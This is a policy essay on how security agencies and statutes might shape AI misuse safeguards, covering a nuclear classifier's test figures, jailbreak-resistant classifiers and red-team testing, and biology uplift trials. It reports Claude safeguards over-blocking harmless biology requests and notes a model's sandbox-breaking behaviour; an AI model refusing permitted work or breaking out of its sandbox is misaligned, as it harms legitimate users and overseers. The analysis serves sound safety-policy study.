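An agency's involvement does not by itself show that a safeguard works. A company should get credit for seeking expert help, and the agency's endorsement is useful if the safeguard works, but someone still has to show that it does.

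### Restriction is futile

The NSA was reportedly considering restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. According to The Block, Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American firms could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cooperate with the government, partly agree. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they wrote that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

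The same argument weakens the case for misuse safeguards in general. Suppose Claude refuses a dangerous request, and the person who made it downloads a free model that answers just as well. The refusal has prevented no harm, while the safeguard still inconveniences the students and engineers it flags by mistake. A safeguard can prevent only the harm that the best available unguarded model could not have helped cause.

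The objection depends on rival models being about as capable at about the same time. The reply is that even a short lead is useful. If a downloadable model takes nine months to match a leading one, a safeguard on the leading model gives defenders nine months to prepare. Breaking Defense describes how Anthropic used such a lead in 2026, when it delayed the public release of Claude Mythos and shared a preview with 150 participants in cyber defence, hoping they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, an Atlantic Council contributor, sees a similar advantage in the June order, which gives the government a way to strengthen its own systems and critical infrastructure before a release.

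The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A software company can fix a flaw in nine months, and the fix will still work after attackers get a better model. A city threatened by a nuclear weapon has no comparable fix, so there the safeguard mostly postpones the danger.

VandeHei's account of the encryption episode weakens the premise in two further ways. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, so a foreign laboratory with the same idea would need that computing power too. Some intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the companies' work. If China does depend partly on theft, a pause in American research would also slow China's progress. Soghoian is probably right that nobody can keep such discoveries to one country for good, but the restrictions could still be worthwhile if they last until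 most systems have moved to safer encryption.

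## The case for involving agencies only under public rules

Several critics of the June order object less to government review itself than to how it works now, and the third position builds on that objection. Nuclear scientists and codebreakers would keep advising developers and testing models, but an act of Congress would define what they may do. A civilian body would lead, the criteria would be public, reviews would have a deadline, and a company could appeal.

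Suppose the NSA concludes that an unreleased model is too good at breaking into networks. Under the order, the company has to accept the label. Under public rules, the NSA would take its evidence to the civilian body, which would have to decide by a fixed date and tell the company which published criterion the model had failed. The company could then challenge the decision before a judge, who could read any secret evidence in private.

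Nobody has proposed the whole package. Each of the main proposals contains part of it, and they differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

### Whether the government could stop a release

Anthropic wrote its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the day the administration forced its newest models offline. In it, the company said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic (2026) had published a framework describing such a process two days earlier.

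The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results and bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency could then act in four situations:

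1. The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards running.

Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency further. One would bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Another would require the agency to sue, so that a judge rather than an official would impose any fine or ban. In an emergency, the agency could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

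These limits would make it hard to punish a company for political reasons, but they would also keep the government from acting in the case that most worries supporters of close partnership. If an agency had secret grounds to fear a model and the evaluator missed the danger, the agency could do nothing. Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually do the evaluating, and its findings would then be grounds for action. But the limit on discretion would be much weaker if one part of the government acted on another part's findings.

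The framework's four risks do not include nuclear weapons, where Anthropic most needed the government's help, so the NNSA's work with the company would presumably stay voluntary. The framework also does not name the agency that would enforce it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published alongside the framework, takes the Federal Aviation Administration as a model, so he seems to have a civilian regulator in mind.

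Under OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release and finish by a legal deadline, but it could only recommend changes. The company would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. If the government understaffs CAISI, automatic permission leaves the public bearing the risk, whereas an extension causes the company to lose sales. Khan also calculates that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its current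 funding, and expects the money to go mainly to scarce experts and classified computers.

A civilian lead would also raise a practical problem. CAISI's staff would need clearances, and the NSA and other agencies would need a channel for passing secret material to a Commerce Department test. Khan thinks sharing the intelligence may prove harder than gathering it. Even a law requiring agencies to cooperate could not easily make them volunteer what they know.

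### Smaller repairs to the June order

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the order and its classified benchmark. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's October 2026 paper, objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as outside assessors. These centres already do classified work in secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, where the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor has checked them.

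This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less about political pressure, because the centres depend on government funding and the department that would appoint them includes the NSA.

Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A power company that was turned down could then check whether it met them, and outsiders could ask why one political party's committee had qualified and the other's had not.

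Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a still more modest request in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish its research again. He argued that through CAISI's published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, American businesses had learned of security flaws in products they might otherwise have used. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for a new law or an open version of the classified benchmark. CAISI was still not publishing in November, so the letter seems to have achieved little.

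Hickok argued that the order should have gone further by creating a public evaluation standard and building on CAISI's existing agreements with developers.

### The bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make federal testing compulsory for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

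The department would offer classified testing, including attacks by red teams as skilled as serious criminals or spies. Developers would have to take part, but nothing in the bill lets the department reject a model that does badly. The department would send the developer a formal report and, within 360 days of the law's passage, give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

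The bill supplies a statute and a civilian department, though one that also maintains the nuclear stockpile, but no public test criteria, deadline for finishing a test, or appeal. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later Hawley was promoting a different idea, making companies liable for harm their AI agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his answer to executives who wanted a part in drafting the rules: "No to them writing the regulations."

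Two other drafts put the Commerce Department in charge. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment in June, would make developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophe and submit to audits by independent organisations that the department oversees. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), the bill would also override state laws on AI models for three years.

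The second, a Senate draft, came closest to the third position. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

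All these bills and drafts will have to start over in January, when a new Congress takes office. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the votes needed to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, but Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

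On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits on AI, in separate statements made within hours of each other and collected two days later in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Only Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law in any detail. He asked for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said companies should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

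These statements were mostly about losing control of AI, so they are weak evidence of what the companies want from security agencies on misuse. But they show that two of the largest developers would now accept binding limits of some kind.

### Is the law too slow?

Supporters of close partnership can cite Amodei's own writing against his proposal. He wrote in June that Congress may take several years to act, and that AI could change beyond recognition in that time. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat who wants new rules, has compared the Senate's pace to a glacier's, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*. The White House, by contrast, finished its testing framework about two months after the June order.

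Passing a law does not end the delay. Khan cites a 2022 act that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled on how to define an attack serious enough to report.

Congress could reduce the problem by fixing the procedure in law and letting an agency update the technical thresholds. But under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, any new definition of the systems it covers would need another act of Congress. That could matter soon, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic would have the agency review the criteria every year. But the easier it is for an agency to change its rules, the more discretion it has, which is what critics of the June order complain about. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons, which also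 takes time.

The objection is strong against stopping cooperation until Congress acts, but much weaker against passing a law while cooperation continues. The NNSA began testing Claude without a new statute and could keep doing so during a long debate. Khan sees more danger in Congress cancelling state laws before the federal tests that would replace them exist.

### What the government could publish

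The other objection from supporters of partnership is that public rules help attackers. This is true of some details and not of others. An examination board publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal, and keeps only the questions secret. An AI testing programme could divide its information in a similar way:

| Detail | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies and models the law covers | Yes | A limit on revenue or training size says nothing about defences |
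| Who decides, by when, and how to appeal | Yes | These rules bind officials and give an attacker nothing to use |
| Criteria for early access | Yes | The names of the chosen firms need more care, because thieves might target them |
| Test questions and risk indicators | No | They show which topics matter, and developers could train a model to pass |
| Software flaws found in testing | After repair | Until then, publication tells attackers where to strike |
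| Test results | Depends on the danger | See below |

Deciding which test results to publish is difficult. In cybersecurity, attackers would learn little from a statement that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, since developers announce such abilities themselves. A judge could also hold the NSA to that statement. For nuclear weapons, even a result published without details could do harm. If the government announced that a model had revealed a design secret, anyone trying to build a bomb would know which model to attack. In such cases, it might be safe to publish only that a test took place, who ran it and whether the company acted on the result.

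Someone also has to stop officials and companies from hiding too much. Anthropic would let developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details from public reports, as long as they say what kind of material they removed. The evaluator would read the full version and state publicly whether the cuts were justified. Khan wants a regulator to hold the full version as well, and an adjudicator to settle disputes, because the labels "security" and "proprietary" can be applied to almost anything. Both proposals concern company reports, but the same method would work for a classified benchmark if a judge or inspector with a security clearance compared the benchmark with a public summary.

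### Would a statute entrench the agencies?

People who distrust the agencies worry instead that a law would make permanent what a president can now undo. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after returning to office, and a successor could do the same to the June order. Repealing a statute is much harder. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a security blogger's commentary on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate developers and no new money. But the blogger considers the duty to hand over information, backed by fines, to be regulation in all but name, and certain to grow into a full regulatory scheme. The bill gives this fear some support, since it tells the department to draw up options for overseeing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

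But the June order already lets the NSA decide which models to label, and the administration has taken a model off the market. A statute with a right of appeal would at least let companies contest such decisions, so the worry is a stronger objection to this bill than to statutes in general. The seven-year limit also helps, because the department would have to justify the programme to Congress before continuing it.

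A law could also entrench the large companies. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern by exempting most start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

Khan is more concerned about who writes the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and Khan thinks a neutral law that rests on industry's benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. CAISI needs the companies' help because they employ most of the people who understand these models. Khan would let them contribute but would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over their content.

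## Does secret knowledge make a safeguard better? Nuclear weapons and biology compared

Supporters of close cooperation claim that secret knowledge helps a safeguard catch more dangerous conversations or bother fewer innocent people. The best public evidence is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA, because Anthropic has described how the two sides made it and how it scored in a test. Biology is a useful comparison because most of the relevant knowledge is public and Anthropic has assessed the danger mainly with its own staff and private partners.

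### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year, and what they learned shaped the shareable list of risk indicators that the agency then gave Anthropic. The people who made the list therefore knew which facts matter to a weapon designer and how Claude responds to questions about them.

The indicators had to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned them into a classifier that labels queries as they arrive.

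The two sides then needed conversations to test the classifier on. Anthropic describes this as the hardest part of the project, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data. They settled on synthetic (invented) prompts. Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate many more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives a total of more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

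So the agency's knowledge entered the work through the list, the sample prompts and the check on the labels. The check may be as useful as the list, because a developer working alone cannot tell which of its labels are wrong.

This method's weakness is that all three contributions came from one agency. If the NNSA overlooked a route to a weapon, that route would probably be missing from all of them, and the classifier would still get a high score. New prompts from weapons scientists who had never seen the list would be a harder test.

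Anthropic next ran the classifier on a percentage of live Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from company red-teamers who did not know about it. This unplanned test is better evidence than the synthetic one in one respect, since nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers were Anthropic employees doing routine work, and a person who really wanted a weapon would have more reason to disguise the request.

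A classifier also protects only the conversations it runs on, and Anthropic did not say what percentage that was. A year later, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a similar gap in the company's biological safeguards.

### What the test figures show

In the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. It labelled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts benign. Axios first reported this 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the error.

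Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages give the answer. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed:

0.052 × *p* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were concerning, though rounding in the published figures means the share could be anywhere from about 71% to 75%. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

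The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts in the test. Anthropic says this suggests that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 81 prompts are too few to support that. If the classifier flagged 3.6% of benign conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.964 to the power of 81) of getting through 81 of them without a mistake. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score on 81 prompts therefore allows a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. The detection rate is more certain because the test had more concerning prompts than benign ones. The same kind of calculation puts it between about 91% and 97% for prompts like those in the test.

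The 96% accuracy figure, which led most of the news coverage, is the least informative because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

The misses may matter less than they seem, since someone working on a weapon would probably need many conversations. If the classifier had an independent 94.8% chance of catching each one, only about one person in 7,000 would get through three conversations unnoticed. In practice the chances are not independent, because a person who finds wording that works can use it again. It would help to know whether the 11 or so misses had something in common, such as a topic or style of question, and the NNSA could tell Anthropic this without telling the public.

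### False alarms when misuse is rare

If, as before, one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who wants a weapon and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, ten million conversations would include 100 concerning ones. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

The result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, as the following figures for the same ten million conversations show:

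| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, about the most the synthetic test allows | 400,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1%, the assumption above | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate from 94.8% to 100% would add only five real flags. Almost all the improvement has to come from fewer false flags on benign conversations, of which the synthetic test had the fewest examples. To show with prompts alone that the false-flag rate was below 0.001%, Anthropic would need about 300,000 benign examples with no false flags. A model could easily write them, but NNSA staff could not check them all.

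Live traffic offers a much easier way to measure the classifier's false-positive rate. When nearly every conversation is benign, nearly every flag is a mistake, so the share of conversations flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate. Anthropic must know this share. Publishing it would reveal nothing about any user and almost nothing about the indicators, yet the company has said only that the classifier performed well on real conversations, which were "more complex and surprising" than the test data.

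Anthropic did describe one kind of mistake the classifier made. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic reports that hierarchical summarization, its method of reviewing flagged conversations together, then correctly labelled them as discussions of current affairs.

If such a second step cleared 99 of every 100 false flags in the example and kept all the real ones, about 100 false flags would remain beside the 95 real ones, and about half the cases a human reviewer saw would deserve attention. The step would do more harm if it also cleared some of the real ones, and Anthropic has not said whether this happens.

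The Middle East episode also shows a limit to what weapons experts can contribute. The NNSA knows what a dangerous question looks like, but unlike Anthropic, it has no particular knowledge of what millions of ordinary people ask a chatbot when a war is in the news. Secret knowledge should therefore help most in catching dangerous questions that a safeguard would otherwise miss, while reducing false alarms depends more on the developer's knowledge of its users.

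A developer can also build a fairly effective safeguard from written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a defense against jailbreaks that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version was trained on synthetic examples generated from plain-language rules about what Claude may help with, and it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In the second version, a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second version refused 0.05% of harmless queries (third row of the table). Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious vulnerability.

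Anthropic does not attribute these results to secret indicators. The results also include a false-refusal rate from real use, which the nuclear classifier's published results lack. But they do not show that secret knowledge is unnecessary. The red-teamers tested whether people could get past the rules, and rules that left out an important nuclear topic would pass that test. The two systems serve different purposes, and a developer could run both.

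### How much of the knowledge is secret

Even for nuclear weapons, some design knowledge is public. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

The episode counts against Khlaaf's objection, since a capable model might work from public facts too, but it also suggests that a determined student can produce a design without a model or a spy. A design on paper may not work, and Phillips could not test his. The government's experts could judge it far better than he could, and a developer whose model produces a plausible design is in much the same position as Phillips.

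By contrast, language models learn biology from scientific papers, books and online discussions, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains. Within a year, Claude went from underperforming leading experts to comfortably beating them on a virology troubleshooting test. Anthropic puts biology first because a virus can spread far beyond its original target, and because equipment and materials that once held people back have become cheaper and easier to get.

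Skill remains scarce. Biologists talk of tacit knowledge, which includes things that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction is ready, and tricks that nobody writes down. No government has classified this knowledge. Graduate students learn it from the person at the next bench, so in biology a developer most needs to know whether a model can replace that person.

Some biological knowledge is secret too. The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969, and some of what it learned remains classified. But a developer can hire virologists who are free to discuss nearly everything else.

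### A trial with 153 novices

Early studies of uplift in biology measured the quality of written plans. In Anthropic's own trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2024 and found no sign of uplift. Even the group without Claude did surprisingly well, so the trial was largely inconclusive.

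Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using a model. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory.

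The participants had five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions or teacher, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells. In that task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of the tasks, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks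 and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty runs from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

These results could be read as reassuring. Models that beat experts on written tests did not make novices competent virologists, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle a flask may teach more than reading about it. The models also gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, which a novice would have trouble noticing. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

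But the trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that, by their later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones, so a novice working alone would have a harder time than these figures suggest. But eight weeks is a short time for someone with a serious purpose, and a more practised user might have got more help from the AI, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

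The trial's biggest limitation is its date. When it began in June 2025, participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. The trial covers none of the models released since, including Claude Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

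Nearly everything that stopped the participants was a lack of skill or judgement, or an unreliable answer. A novice who asks why some cells are dying looks like a student with the same problem, and a list of secret topics would not help anyone tell them apart.

### What this means for biological classifiers

Because dangerous and harmless questions overlap so much, Anthropic has blocked whole fields of biology on its most capable public models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions would get a user moved to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November,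 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). If Fable 5.1 kept the August change, the two cuts together removed about nine in ten of the original blocks.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. If so, the company had been refusing a lot of harmless work for little benefit, as supporters of cooperation would expect from a developer that has to guess. It then corrected much of the error through its own experience. An agency's list would probably have spared it only part of that effort. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic vets the researchers who need help with them, as it does in cybersecurity.

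Misuse cases from the past year support the same conclusion. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which researchers sought help with potentially dangerous work. In one, from May 2026, Anthropic's classifier flagged a request to draft a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The user was affiliated with a military research institute and, after Claude refused, tried to reach less restricted models. The headline overstates the evidence, since Anthropic stressed that vaccine research often uses the same methods as weapons work. The company withheld the researchers' names to avoid damaging projects that might be legitimate.

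Anthropic did not need a secret list to catch that request, but it could not tell from the conversation what the institute wanted the research for. An intelligence service that follows the country's military laboratories might know, or might at least know whether the institute had done such work before. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask for a weapon outright and that the danger lies in a series of small, specialised pieces of help. This is another reason why knowledge about the person is more useful than knowledge about the topic.

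### How Anthropic sets biological thresholds

A developer also has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds, defined in its September 2026 system card. CB-1 means that the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, with a known kind of weapon. CB-2 means that it can functionally substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a new kind of weapon.

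Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the first threshold, so it treats its strongest models as if they had. This makes the weak evidence from laboratory trials less important. If the models have not crossed the threshold, the safeguards block some requests unnecessarily. Lifting them would require a much clearer result from the trial of novices.

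Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an updated definition of the second threshold. According to The Next Web, the old definition covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers models that can substitute for scarce experts. The company said its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. That level of uplift would have come close to meeting the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording leaves out every other way a model might help with a novel weapon.

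The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September rested on several kinds of evidence:

- Experts in biology, chemistry and biodefence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.
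- Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.
- On automated tests, the model scored 0.58 in virology troubleshooting, where experts average 0.22. It also passed the mark that Anthropic considers notable on two long virology tasks.

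Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still applied the tighter restrictions on dual-use biology that it had chosen for the previous model.

The crop-disease exercise is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If a generalist with the model can match a specialist, the model has replaced some scarce expertise, at least for one defensive problem over two days. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely closed the gap, but relies on the specialists' remaining advantage, such as spotting a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. With only two specialist teams and three generalist teams, the result could easily have been different.

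In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 also did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the main figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still a poor judge of whether an idea was new.

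Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reaches it. The company gathers a great deal of data and, as the scores rise, decides whether they have risen enough, without having said beforehand what score would be enough. He doubts that this method would anticipate a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on models failing to show good judgement and original ideas in exercises with people. Such exercises are slow and expensive, and the company now releases a new model every couple of months.

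One proposed fix is to add steps between the two thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers should commit in advance to the results that would trigger more protection, so that they cannot reinterpret them afterwards. Partial evidence would be enough to trigger more protection, which would make decisions more cautious. Anthropic already adds protection below CB-2, so this would mostly make its existing practice a rule. The rule would be useful mainly when the company was short of money or behind a competitor.

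### What agencies have contributed in biology

Little of this evidence came from security agencies. Anthropic's named partners for the biological tests of Mythos 5.1 include the non-profit SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In 2025 Anthropic said it had "benefited immensely" from voluntary work with CAISI and the UK AISI, but it did not say what it had changed as a result. Help Net Security lists the UK AISI among the three outside bodies that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, but that passage is about the model's own unsafe behaviour, not weapons.

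Anthropic wrote that governments have special knowledge of "the plans and intentions of threat actors". It added that its own evaluations concentrate on non-experts, though helping them is far from the only way AI could add to the danger. This is a more specific request for intelligence about people and programmes, which trials with undergraduates cannot supply.

Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, divide the work in a similar way for both kinds of weapon. They convened more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, the national laboratories and elsewhere at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. They argue that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that experts on weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it creates a concrete risk. They want a standing forum where the two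 groups would decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. In biology, many of those experts work at universities and need no clearance to take part.

### Where secret knowledge adds most, and what would show it

An agency's secret knowledge probably adds most to a safeguard where the facts are classified, where a few details matter far more than the rest, and where nobody can run a full test. Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions. In biology, agencies can add most by knowing who is trying to do what. Experts without access to secrets can do most of the rest, and can use laboratory trials to find their mistakes.

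That judgement rests on the structure of the problem, and there is little direct evidence for it. The missing comparison, between a nuclear classifier built with the NNSA's list and one built without it, would take little work. Anthropic could write its own indicators from public sources, train a second classifier on them, and run both on the same concerning prompts, written by NNSA scientists who had not worked on the list. If the classifier built with the list caught 95% and the other caught 85%, about 150 prompts would usually be enough to show the difference, and the original test contained more than that.

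The same comparison on a sample of real conversations would show which classifier produced fewer false alarms. It would also test the claim that expert knowledge helps a classifier avoid flagging harmless work. The only evidence for that claim so far is a perfect score on about 81 invented prompts. The NNSA could see every result and let Anthropic publish the two pairs of percentages. If the classifiers did equally well, other developers could protect their models without waiting for an agency's help.

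For biology, the most useful missing evidence is a larger laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues' experience suggests that it should run longer, or use tasks that more people can finish, so that it could detect a real effect. It should include people with some laboratory training as well as complete beginners, since Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with science degrees and half of the 2025 participants came from outside biology. Such a trial would take months, and its models would again be out of date by the time the results came out.

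## What each side can tell the other

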